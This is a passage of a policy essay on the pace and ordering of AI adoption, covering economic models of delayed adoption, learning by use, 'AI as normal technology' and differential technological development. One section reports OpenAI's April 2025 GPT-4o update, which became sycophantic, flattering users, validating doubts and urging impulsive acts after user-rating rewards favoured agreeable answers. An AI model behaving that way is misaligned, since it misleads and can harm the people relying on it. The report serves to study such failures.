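| μ | Probability that the new technology will ever cause a disaster, given what people know so far | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 5%, or once in 20 years on average |
| η | Probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage in an affected sector, as a multiple of Q_N | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |

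Acemoglu and Lensman chose the initial 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. They do not present the figure as a measurement.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one will ever come. By Bayes' rule, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), so it drops from 20% to 13% after ten years without a disaster, to 8% after twenty and to 3% after forty.

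Now imagine a planner who wants the best result for society and decides when each sector should switch. Before a disaster, a sector can change technologies freely, so the planner only has to ask whether using the new one is worthwhile at that moment. It is if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology for a year. On the right, μλη is the approximate chance that the disaster arrives that year and traps the sector, and the brackets contain the loss if it does. The first part of that loss is today's value of all the output the old technology would have produced. The second is today's value of the damage beyond what the new technology still produces. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives today's value of yearly amounts that grow forever.

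Suppose that δ is 2 in a sector, that the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and that the old technology's output is 100 in the year of the decision. In year 20, the new technology would add about 13 units of output, but the expected loss from being trapped is about 27, so the sector should wait. In year 30, the gain is about 20 and the expected loss about 18, so it should switch. By then, the new technology's lead has grown, and ten more years without a disaster have made one less likely.

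Sectors with less at stake pass this test earlier, so the best adoption path is gradual. The next table applies the formula to the whole economy, assuming no disaster has occurred.

| Year | Share of sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows by 2.6% | Share if it grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
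| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, even though people learn less each year, because the damage a planner can accept is roughly proportional to 1/μ. When μ falls from 20% to 10%, the acceptable damage about doubles. When μ falls from 4% to 2%, a much smaller change, the acceptable damage also about doubles, but from a higher level, so more sectors qualify. This pattern depends on how the sectors differ. If they all face the same damage but gain different amounts of output, learning by itself tends to make adoption slow down over time.

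The long delay at the start comes partly from assuming that both technologies are equally productive in year 0. While the new one offers almost no advantage, a small risk is enough to rule it out. If it started out more than 25% more productive, the least harmful sectors would switch immediately under the same formula. With the slower-growing technology, all sectors would then have switched after about 34 years instead of 43.

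### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology spreads more slowly after the first two decades. The illustrative sector shows why. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, by year 30 it would add 72 units of output instead of 20. But the expected loss from being trapped would be 120 instead of 18, so the sector should wait until about year 37 instead of year 29.

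Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. In their model, damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a technology that improves quickly also becomes more dangerous quickly, as when better writing tools produce more convincing disinformation. Fast growth also places more of the technology's value in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses only a small part of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the planner puts off adoption almost entirely, because the future benefits are nearly unlimited and so is the harm from being unable to stop using the technology.

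Both reasons depend on assumptions, and changing those assumptions can change the answer. Acemoglu and Lensman show in an appendix that if damage stays fixed while the technology improves, faster growth leads to faster adoption. They argue, however, that many of the feared harms from AI do grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less obvious for harms such as students losing the habit of writing for themselves, which a mediocre model might cause just as easily as an excellent one.

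The discount rate matters just as much. In the fast case, growth of 3.8% is only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate of 4%, which makes the trapped sector's losses enormous. If people discounted the future at 6% instead, all sectors should have switched after about 24 years with the faster technology and 31 years with the slower one, so faster progress would call for less delay. Policymakers should take seriously the possibility that faster progress calls for more delay, but it is not a general rule.

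### Why private firms switch too early

A firm makes the same comparison as the planner, but counts only the damage it will bear itself, γ, which is at most δ. Replacing δ with γ makes the right side of the formula smaller, so the firm switches sooner. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, γ is the square root of δ, so a firm in the most harmful sector bears about 2.2 of the 5 units of damage. On those assumptions and with the slower-growing technology, every firm has switched after about 31 years, whereas the planner would wait 43.

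Firms may also switch in the wrong order. The planner would start with sectors where a disaster would do little damage, where switching back is likely to be possible, and where the new technology is especially productive. Firms care about damage to themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. If firms bear the least damage in the sectors where a disaster would harm society most, those sectors switch first.

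A tax on using the new technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores. A uniform tax is generally not enough, because although it delays everyone, the firms that risk the least themselves still adopt first. It can produce the best outcome only when the technology is most dangerous to firms in the same sectors where it is most dangerous to society. If sectors rank in exactly the opposite order on these two dangers, the best uniform tax keeps every sector out until a certain date and then lets them all in at once.

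Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors below a certain level of social damage may switch freely while the others must wait until a fixed date. A well-chosen sandbox is better than no regulation whenever firms ignore some of the damage, and adding a uniform tax generally improves it further. The sandbox requires less information than separate taxes because the government only has to sort sectors into two groups. But the government still has to know roughly which sectors could do the most harm, which is part of what nobody knows when a side effect is unanticipated.

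### Learning by waiting

The assumption most open to dispute is that people learn just by waiting. In the model, a disaster is equally likely to come to light whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. With the slower-growing technology, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, yet the planner grows steadily more confident that the technology is safe because no disaster has come to light. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, and add that people can recognize many possible misuses before a technology is in full use.

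Some harms can be studied before AI is widely used. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and they can run disinformation experiments on a few hundred volunteers. But the effects of AI on schools or elections may appear only when large numbers of people use it. If nobody is using it, a year without visible harm is no evidence about those effects, and μ should not change. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors first could be worthwhile, but they also acknowledge that early adoption may increase the risk.

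Waiting sacrifices little in the model for two further reasons. The first is that the new technology keeps improving even if no sector uses it, so a sector that switches late gets a better version. In reality, customers fund much of developers' research, so a long delay in adoption might slow the improvement. The model is about when to use a technology that others continue to develop, whereas many calls to slow frontier AI are about development itself. The second reason is that the planner counts only output, so the model leaves out deaths from the lack of a medicine that the new technology could have provided. Including those deaths would favour earlier adoption in medicine, though not necessarily in social media.

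Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also starts with a probability of disaster, a rate of arrival and a range of damages. These stand in for harms that people have not identified, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. If people can choose them well only after watching the technology in use, a long wait will not help them do so. The economist Joshua Gans assumes that people learn about harms through use, and he reaches the opposite conclusion about the speed of adoption.

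## The case for using new capabilities in order to learn what goes wrong

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner can learn by waiting because evidence about harm arrives with time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms by adopting the technology, so a planner who waits learns nothing and faces the same decision later.

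Tests can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Epic, an American medical-records company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the case. A careful audit could have caught the problem with that input, so the case is better evidence that testers overlook faults than that this one could be found only through use.

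Gans's stronger reason for doubting laboratory tests is that people change their behaviour in response to a technology. Tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the laboratory. A trial of AI in schools might show students losing motivation because assessment has become harder, but end before the gains from personal tuition appear. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

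### The same decision under two ways of learning

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses x, the share of possible users who get the technology. Full use brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full use then also does damage d, which is larger than b. Use by a smaller share scales both down. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x. If no harm appears, the probability that it is harmful falls to

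μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

If the probability of harm, μ, starts at 20% and half of users adopt, one period without visible harm lowers it to 11%. Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman describe, which requires only time.

The earlier two-period example fits this model. A benign capability yields +50 per period and a harmful one −150, so b is 50, d is 200, and μ is 20%. Suppose that in one case a full period of use by everyone shows whether the capability is harmful, and in the other a full period of waiting does. The table gives the average total over both periods.

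| How people learn | Can the planner withdraw it? | Wait | Release to half now | Release to everyone now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 10 | 30 | **50** |
| By use | No | 10 | **22.5** | 20 |
| By waiting | Yes | 40 | 45 | **50** |
| By waiting | No | **40** | 30 | 20 |

If the planner can withdraw the capability, releasing it to everyone is best whether people learn by waiting or by use. If they learn by waiting, an immediate release adds only the first period's average gain of 10. If they learn by use, it adds 40, because the planner can also use what they learn to avoid a 20% chance of losing 150 in the second period.

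The two assumptions give opposite advice when the capability looks bad at first. If μ is 30%, a period of use loses 10 on average. A planner who learns by waiting should wait, for a total of 35 instead of 25. A planner who learns by use gets nothing from waiting and 25 from releasing, so it is worth accepting the early loss to find out. With a discount factor δ on the second period, this holds as long as

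μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

That is 40% in the example, where δ is 1. Without any learning, the limit would be b/d, or 25%. (Gans's printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs imply a plus.)

If nobody can withdraw the capability, the planner should be more careful, but should not necessarily wait. At 20%, the best choice is to release it to two thirds of users, which is worth 23.3 in total. At 27%, a period of use loses money on average, but releasing it to about 45% of users is still worth 4, while waiting is worth nothing.

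Small trials do badly in this model. With μ at 30%, releasing a reversible capability to a tenth of users loses 1 and leaves the decision unchanged, because a clean result lowers the probability only to 28%. This follows from the assumption that the chance of discovering a problem equals the share of users given access. The assumption is too pessimistic for harms that affect people individually, since a problem affecting one user in a thousand would almost certainly appear in a trial with ten thousand. The assumption is more reasonable for effects on a whole school system or labour market, which a limited release is poor at detecting.

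Gans adds that finding a harm helps only if people have something else to switch to. His example is nuclear power, where military requirements shaped the early reactor designs and the industry kept building on those designs, even though others might have been safer. He recommends public funding for several kinds of AI architecture, including ones that few people use now. He also expects countries to do too little of this learning through use, because the country that adopts first suffers the harm while others can use what it learns.

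### AI as normal technology

Gans's planner decides how fast a technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly whatever anyone decides, which gives people time to notice problems and respond. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet and may transform society, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Diffusion took about 40 years for electricity in factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American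 adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars, a careful example of learning by use, took more than two decades because each improvement only allowed tests in slightly harder conditions.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. It points out that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a label for some of the harm done by overly agreeable chatbots, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had expected had not materialised. If experts miss real harms and warn of ones that don't occur, rules written in advance will often restrict the wrong things.

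Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and adapt. It includes early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for likely targets. Governments have to put these in place before the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build it, and that a society relying on one barrier is badly exposed when that barrier fails.

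They make some concessions in their 2026 essays. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that governments may have to block some releases because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not know about. They agree that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. But they think restrictions can gain only a few months, so the urgent task is to prepare defences.

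In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure AI's benefits and harms and test for signs of self-improvement. It also said that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". This differs markedly from the 2025 essay, which treated the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant to AI's impacts.

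In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that adoption would stay slow where mistakes are most dangerous. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) disagrees about American critical infrastructure. It finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of core operations there and that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. If this is right, operators have less time to learn from small failures than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

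### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version became excessively flattering, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

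Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing results from a small number of users who were given the new version with results from those who weren't, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid it in its published guidelines. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

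| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

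Users found the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback and its own data, so we can't tell from its account how much the public complaints sped up the decision to roll back the update.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates.

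The episode partly supports learning by use. Over a weekend, millions of people noticed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could restore the old model in about a day. OpenAI also says that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could hardly have learned from internal tests.

But sycophancy was a known risk, and a suitable test might have caught it before launch. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. The limited release also failed, because use produces evidence about a harm only if somebody measures something that the harm makes worse. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether real users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the results favored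 the sycophantic model.

The reversal was quick, but it could not undo what people had already done on ChatGPT's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company published no estimate of how many the update harmed.

### Where learning by use breaks down

Gans restricts his argument to harms that are "not unprecedented", such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. In his model, damage is proportional to use, so a release to 1% of users risks 1% of the damage. That is reasonable for bad advice, but not for a capability that could help one person start a pandemic, since the 1% might include that person. In the example, such a release would bring 0.5 units of benefit per period and risk all 200 units of damage. Releasing a capability is therefore not an acceptable way to learn about a harm that would be intolerable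 even once.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly will not be put in charge of a factory. This is a good answer for accidents that can happen first on a small scale, but it does not apply to attackers, who choose their own tasks. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would instead protect the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they have to be in place before the first attack.

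Slow harms cause a different problem, because the absence of complaints looks like evidence of safety. Suppose a period of full use would reveal a harmful capability only 10% of the time, instead of always. The value of an immediate, reversible release then falls from 50 to 23, and a period that reveals no harm lowers the probability of harm only from 20% to 18.4%. The entrenchment Collingridge described may also make the release irreversible before the evidence arrives.

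People who don't use a product may also be harmed by it, and they have no way to rate it. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, the developer may learn from the attack, but it harms patients who never agreed to be part of that learning. Measures of user satisfaction will not reveal this kind of harm, and the developer loses no customers over it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing models with open weights, because wide access helps defenders and researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. They accept that nobody can recall such a model and that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change the policy. A change would stop later releases but leave the earlier ones in circulation.

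Their general reply to all these cases is that restrictions have drawbacks and can be evaded, while better defences help against attacks from any source. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could take down large shopping sites. Companies responded with safer software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. This history is encouraging about cybersecurity, where a victim can usually recover and repair the flaw, but it is weaker evidence about harms that leave no chance to try again.

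The reply also relies on defences that mostly do not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. RAND (2026), a research institute that also wants resilience to be the central goal of AI policy, concludes that the current wait-and-see approach has failed to strengthen society against AI's pressures. Until governments pay for these defences, society will learn what goes wrong from faster adoption but lack the means to act on it.

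### What would show that the lessons come in time

If a product does harm at a steady rate, the total harm before withdrawal is roughly the daily harm multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice the problem and withdraw the product. With GPT-4o, OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to finish the rollback. If these delays get shorter from one incident to the next, and the same fault does not return in later models, people are learning faster than the harm is growing. The case for learning through use would also be stronger if limited trials revealed most serious faults before general release.

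The case for learning through use would be weaker if first incidents got larger each year, if harms came to light only after institutions depended on the product, or if a developer kept a harmful feature because customers enjoyed it. To detect slow effects, researchers need a comparison group. If some schools adopt an AI tutor two years before similar schools do, differences in how well their students write without help could reveal a harm that neither students nor teachers had noticed. Researchers can't make that comparison if every school adopts the tutor in the same term.

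Current records are too incomplete to settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it omits failures that journalists don't report. Mandatory incident reporting would help, particularly if reports could come from hospitals, schools and other affected outsiders as well as from developers.

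## The case for changing the order in which capabilities arrive

The arguments for building soon, going slowly and learning by use all concern when people should develop or adopt a capability. Supporters of differential technological development ask what else will exist by then. A tool for designing viruses is less dangerous if people can already produce vaccines quickly, whether the tool arrives in five years or in fifty.

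Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests that the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi made one of the earliest attempts to change the order in which capabilities arrive. During the Warring States period, they developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to cities under attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

### From Bostrom's 2002 paper to *Superintelligence*

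In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) started from the premise that people probably can't prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and would make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People do have some power over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, with particular weight on technologies that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies.

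In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country made it.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this premise dismisses bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power did not end the industry, but they plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. A bottleneck can make delay easier. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen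 guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, considers the order of arrival by distinguishing state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which come from making a transition. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics are state risks, while creating superintelligence is a step risk. Delaying superintelligence adds to the state risks, but it may reduce the step risk if people use the time to prepare.

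### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in ten years, the defence against it arrives in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five years is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 9.6% |
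| Defence two years sooner | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 years | 5.9% |
| Danger two years later | Year 12 | Year 15 | 3 years | 5.9% |
| Both five years sooner | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 9.6% |
| Both in half the time | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 years | 4.9% |

Bringing both the dangerous capability and the defence against it forward by five years changes nothing, because the gap between them stays the same. Hastening the defence by two years is as good for safety as delaying the dangerous capability by two years, but the delay also postpones any good uses that capability has.

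If all research goes twice as fast, the gap halves. General acceleration therefore lowers the total risk if the yearly risk stays at 2%. But if attackers also work twice as fast and the yearly risk rises to 4%, the total is 9.7%, and the gain disappears.

The risk may also grow as more people obtain the capability, which is why Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could obtain the weapons. If the annual risk starts at 0.5% and doubles each year, the total risk is 14.7% over a five-year gap but only 3.5% over a three-year gap. A defence that arrives after the first year of danger may therefore still prevent most of the harm.

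### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. At the time, many people worried about advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things from individual molecules, partly because such machines might replicate out of control. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could help people develop defences quickly and so shorten the dangerous period, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he saw was that nanotechnology would make it easier to copy human minds into computers, known as uploading, which might be a better route to superintelligence.

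Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first, but 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if nanotechnology comes first, because humanity faces both risks.

| Assumptions | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology first |
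|---|---|---|
| Each carries a 10% risk | 10% | 19% |
| Rushing doubles the risk from superintelligence | 20% | 19% |
| Superintelligence removes only half the risk from nanotechnology | 14.5% | 19% |
| Nanotechnology carries only a 2% risk | 10% | 11.8% |

The advantage of nine percentage points depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If getting it first means rushing, and rushing doubles its risk, the two orders are almost equally risky, with nanotechnology first very slightly safer. If nanotechnology carries only a 2% risk, a smaller increase in superintelligence's risk is enough to reverse the ranking. The case for superintelligence first therefore requires an estimate of how much safer a few more years of preparation would make it.

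Bostrom's emphasis shifted between 2002, when he wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable, and *Superintelligence*, where he is warier of speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book, he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. In the same discussion, Kenzi Amodei objects by citing the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity and has nothing to do with AI, waiting is more dangerous than it looks.

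The calculation also depends on superintelligence having protective powers that nobody has observed. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Sandberg adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to handle some risks, just as humans, though far more intelligent than other animals, keep inventing things they can't handle well.

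### Which technologies to bring forward

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from existential risk to ordinary technology policy. It advises governments and funders to consider technologies together, because one can change how dangerous another is. They may then have reason to delay or halt technologies that increase a risk, and to advance three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, a co-author, gives historical examples in his chapter.

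| Kind | How it reduces risk | Sandberg's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at power plants; electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the basic technology | Seat belts, crumple zones and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels; replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer |

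The boundaries between the categories are loose, since an airbag does modify a car. The classification is useful mainly for identifying different things to fund when a dangerous technology is too valuable to give up.

Solar power is the best-documented success. Governments and researchers supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Sandberg trusts this example more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Both probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but during arms races and with a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

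Solar power is good evidence that money and persistence can speed up a chosen technology, but weaker evidence that people can foresee a danger and get the protection ready first, because fossil fuels had already been in use for generations. *Differential technology development* (2022) claimed in its original abstract that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, and clean energy fits that claim well.

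Encryption is a better example of acting in advance. A full-scale quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, and researchers are developing replacements before such a machine exists. The replacements have to be in place well before the machine arrives, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them later.

Sandbrink and colleagues became more modest about the idea over time. In 2022 they called it a principle of responsible innovation. By December 2023 they described it as one lens for generating policy options that would still need broader assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and concludes that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable".

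### When changing the timing is feasible

Sandberg's chapter gives a more detailed account of when changing the order of development can work. It helps if the protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on whether it works. Neglected fields are easier to speed up than fashionable ones, especially when a technical core already exists and researchers only have to improve it. Funding also has to speed up the work, and the protective technology has to be reasonably safe itself.

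Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and hard to predict. That is a serious limitation for AI. Reordering particular applications, such as a system that screens DNA orders, may be easier than deciding whether a more capable general model should come sooner or later.

In the arithmetic above, a defence arrives when people start using it, not when it is invented. In the 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Many in the armed forces resented them, and installation lagged for years after the government had ordered it. Sandberg cites a claim that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

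Commercial demand produces some protective technology on its own. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and avoid it. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. The loop works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Funding to change the order of development does the most good in these cases, because customers will not pay for the protection themselves.

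Developing protective capabilities sooner also requires less agreement than delaying dangerous ones. Suppose ten funders judge a project independently, and each has a 10% chance of judging it wrongly. If the project is harmful and one funder is enough to start it, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of going ahead. If it is beneficial, it fails to find support only when all ten are wrong, which almost never happens. Real funders often share the same mistaken beliefs, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. But Sandberg is still right that a good defensive project can survive many rejections, while a ban can fail because of one defector. This advantage disappears if supporters mistake a harmful project for a defence, because it still has the 65% chance of going ahead.

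### Defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), he says he wants faster progress in technologies that make it easier to defend against disease, physical attack, cyberattack and misinformation, as long as those technologies do not give more power to a central authority.

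The condition about central power separates Buterin from Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing. Buterin argues that authorities are often a source of danger or error, and cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He instead favors protection that doesn't require anyone to trust the people in charge.

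He illustrates it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already have strong air filters, people carry devices that detect the virus in a breath, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only 60% of people follow the basic precautions. Simple arithmetic shows how partial defences can combine. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filters that halve transmission reduce this to 1.5, and masks and tests that prevent 40% of the remaining infections reduce it to 0.9. The outbreak then shrinks, which neither measure would have achieved alone.

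Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 proposal came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to rebuild the world's defences, so people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He proposes two measures in response.

One proposal is legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI. Buterin would also consider holding equipment owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that runs a poorly protected data centre would then have a financial reason to secure it before an attack.

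The other is a way to reduce the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could be designed to run only if they received fresh electronic signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's chips running while stopping everyone else's.

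Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. A two-year pause corresponds to the row of the first table in which the danger arrives two years later, and it reduces the total risk only if work on the defence continues during the pause. He claims that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency, but offers no evidence for the ratio. The pause is also hard to reconcile with his own principles, since three organisations could stop most of the world's AI.

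His progress report for 2024 mentions open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air quality and new tools for protecting privacy. These developments show that people are working on the defences he wants, but not how much safer anyone has become.

### Bringing useful AI applications forward

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) apply the same reasoning within AI. They accept that AI is advancing rapidly and identify three classes of applications that people should try to get early.

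| Class | What it would help people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic applications | See problems coming and understand them | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with difficult moral questions |
| Coordination-enabling applications | Reach agreements and keep them | Negotiation tools, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy |
| Risk-targeted applications | Deal with a particular danger | Automated AI safety research, better information security, detection of dangerous pathogens |

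Proponents of changing the order expect commercial developers to build most valuable applications soon after the underlying models make them possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. Extra effort might bring a popular and profitable application forward by only weeks or months, but it might bring forward one that is hard to imagine or unlikely to make money by many months or even years.

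Small speedups can matter when AI is improving quickly. If a model that can design a dangerous pathogen would appear in March and a reliable system for screening DNA orders in June, speeding up the screening system by four months would reverse the order. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that having the protective tool first may not be enough, because people may need time to build other protections on top of it.

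They propose several ways to gain that time:

- **Data:** Researchers can collect examples of the task and devise ways to score it. Developers of a tool that helps officials avoid serious mistakes could train it on a dataset of known errors, and a benchmark for negotiation would give developers something to improve against.
- **Scaffolding:** Engineers can write software around an existing model, giving it tools or dividing a task into steps. The next model may make this work obsolete, but the gain is still worthwhile if it falls in a critical period.
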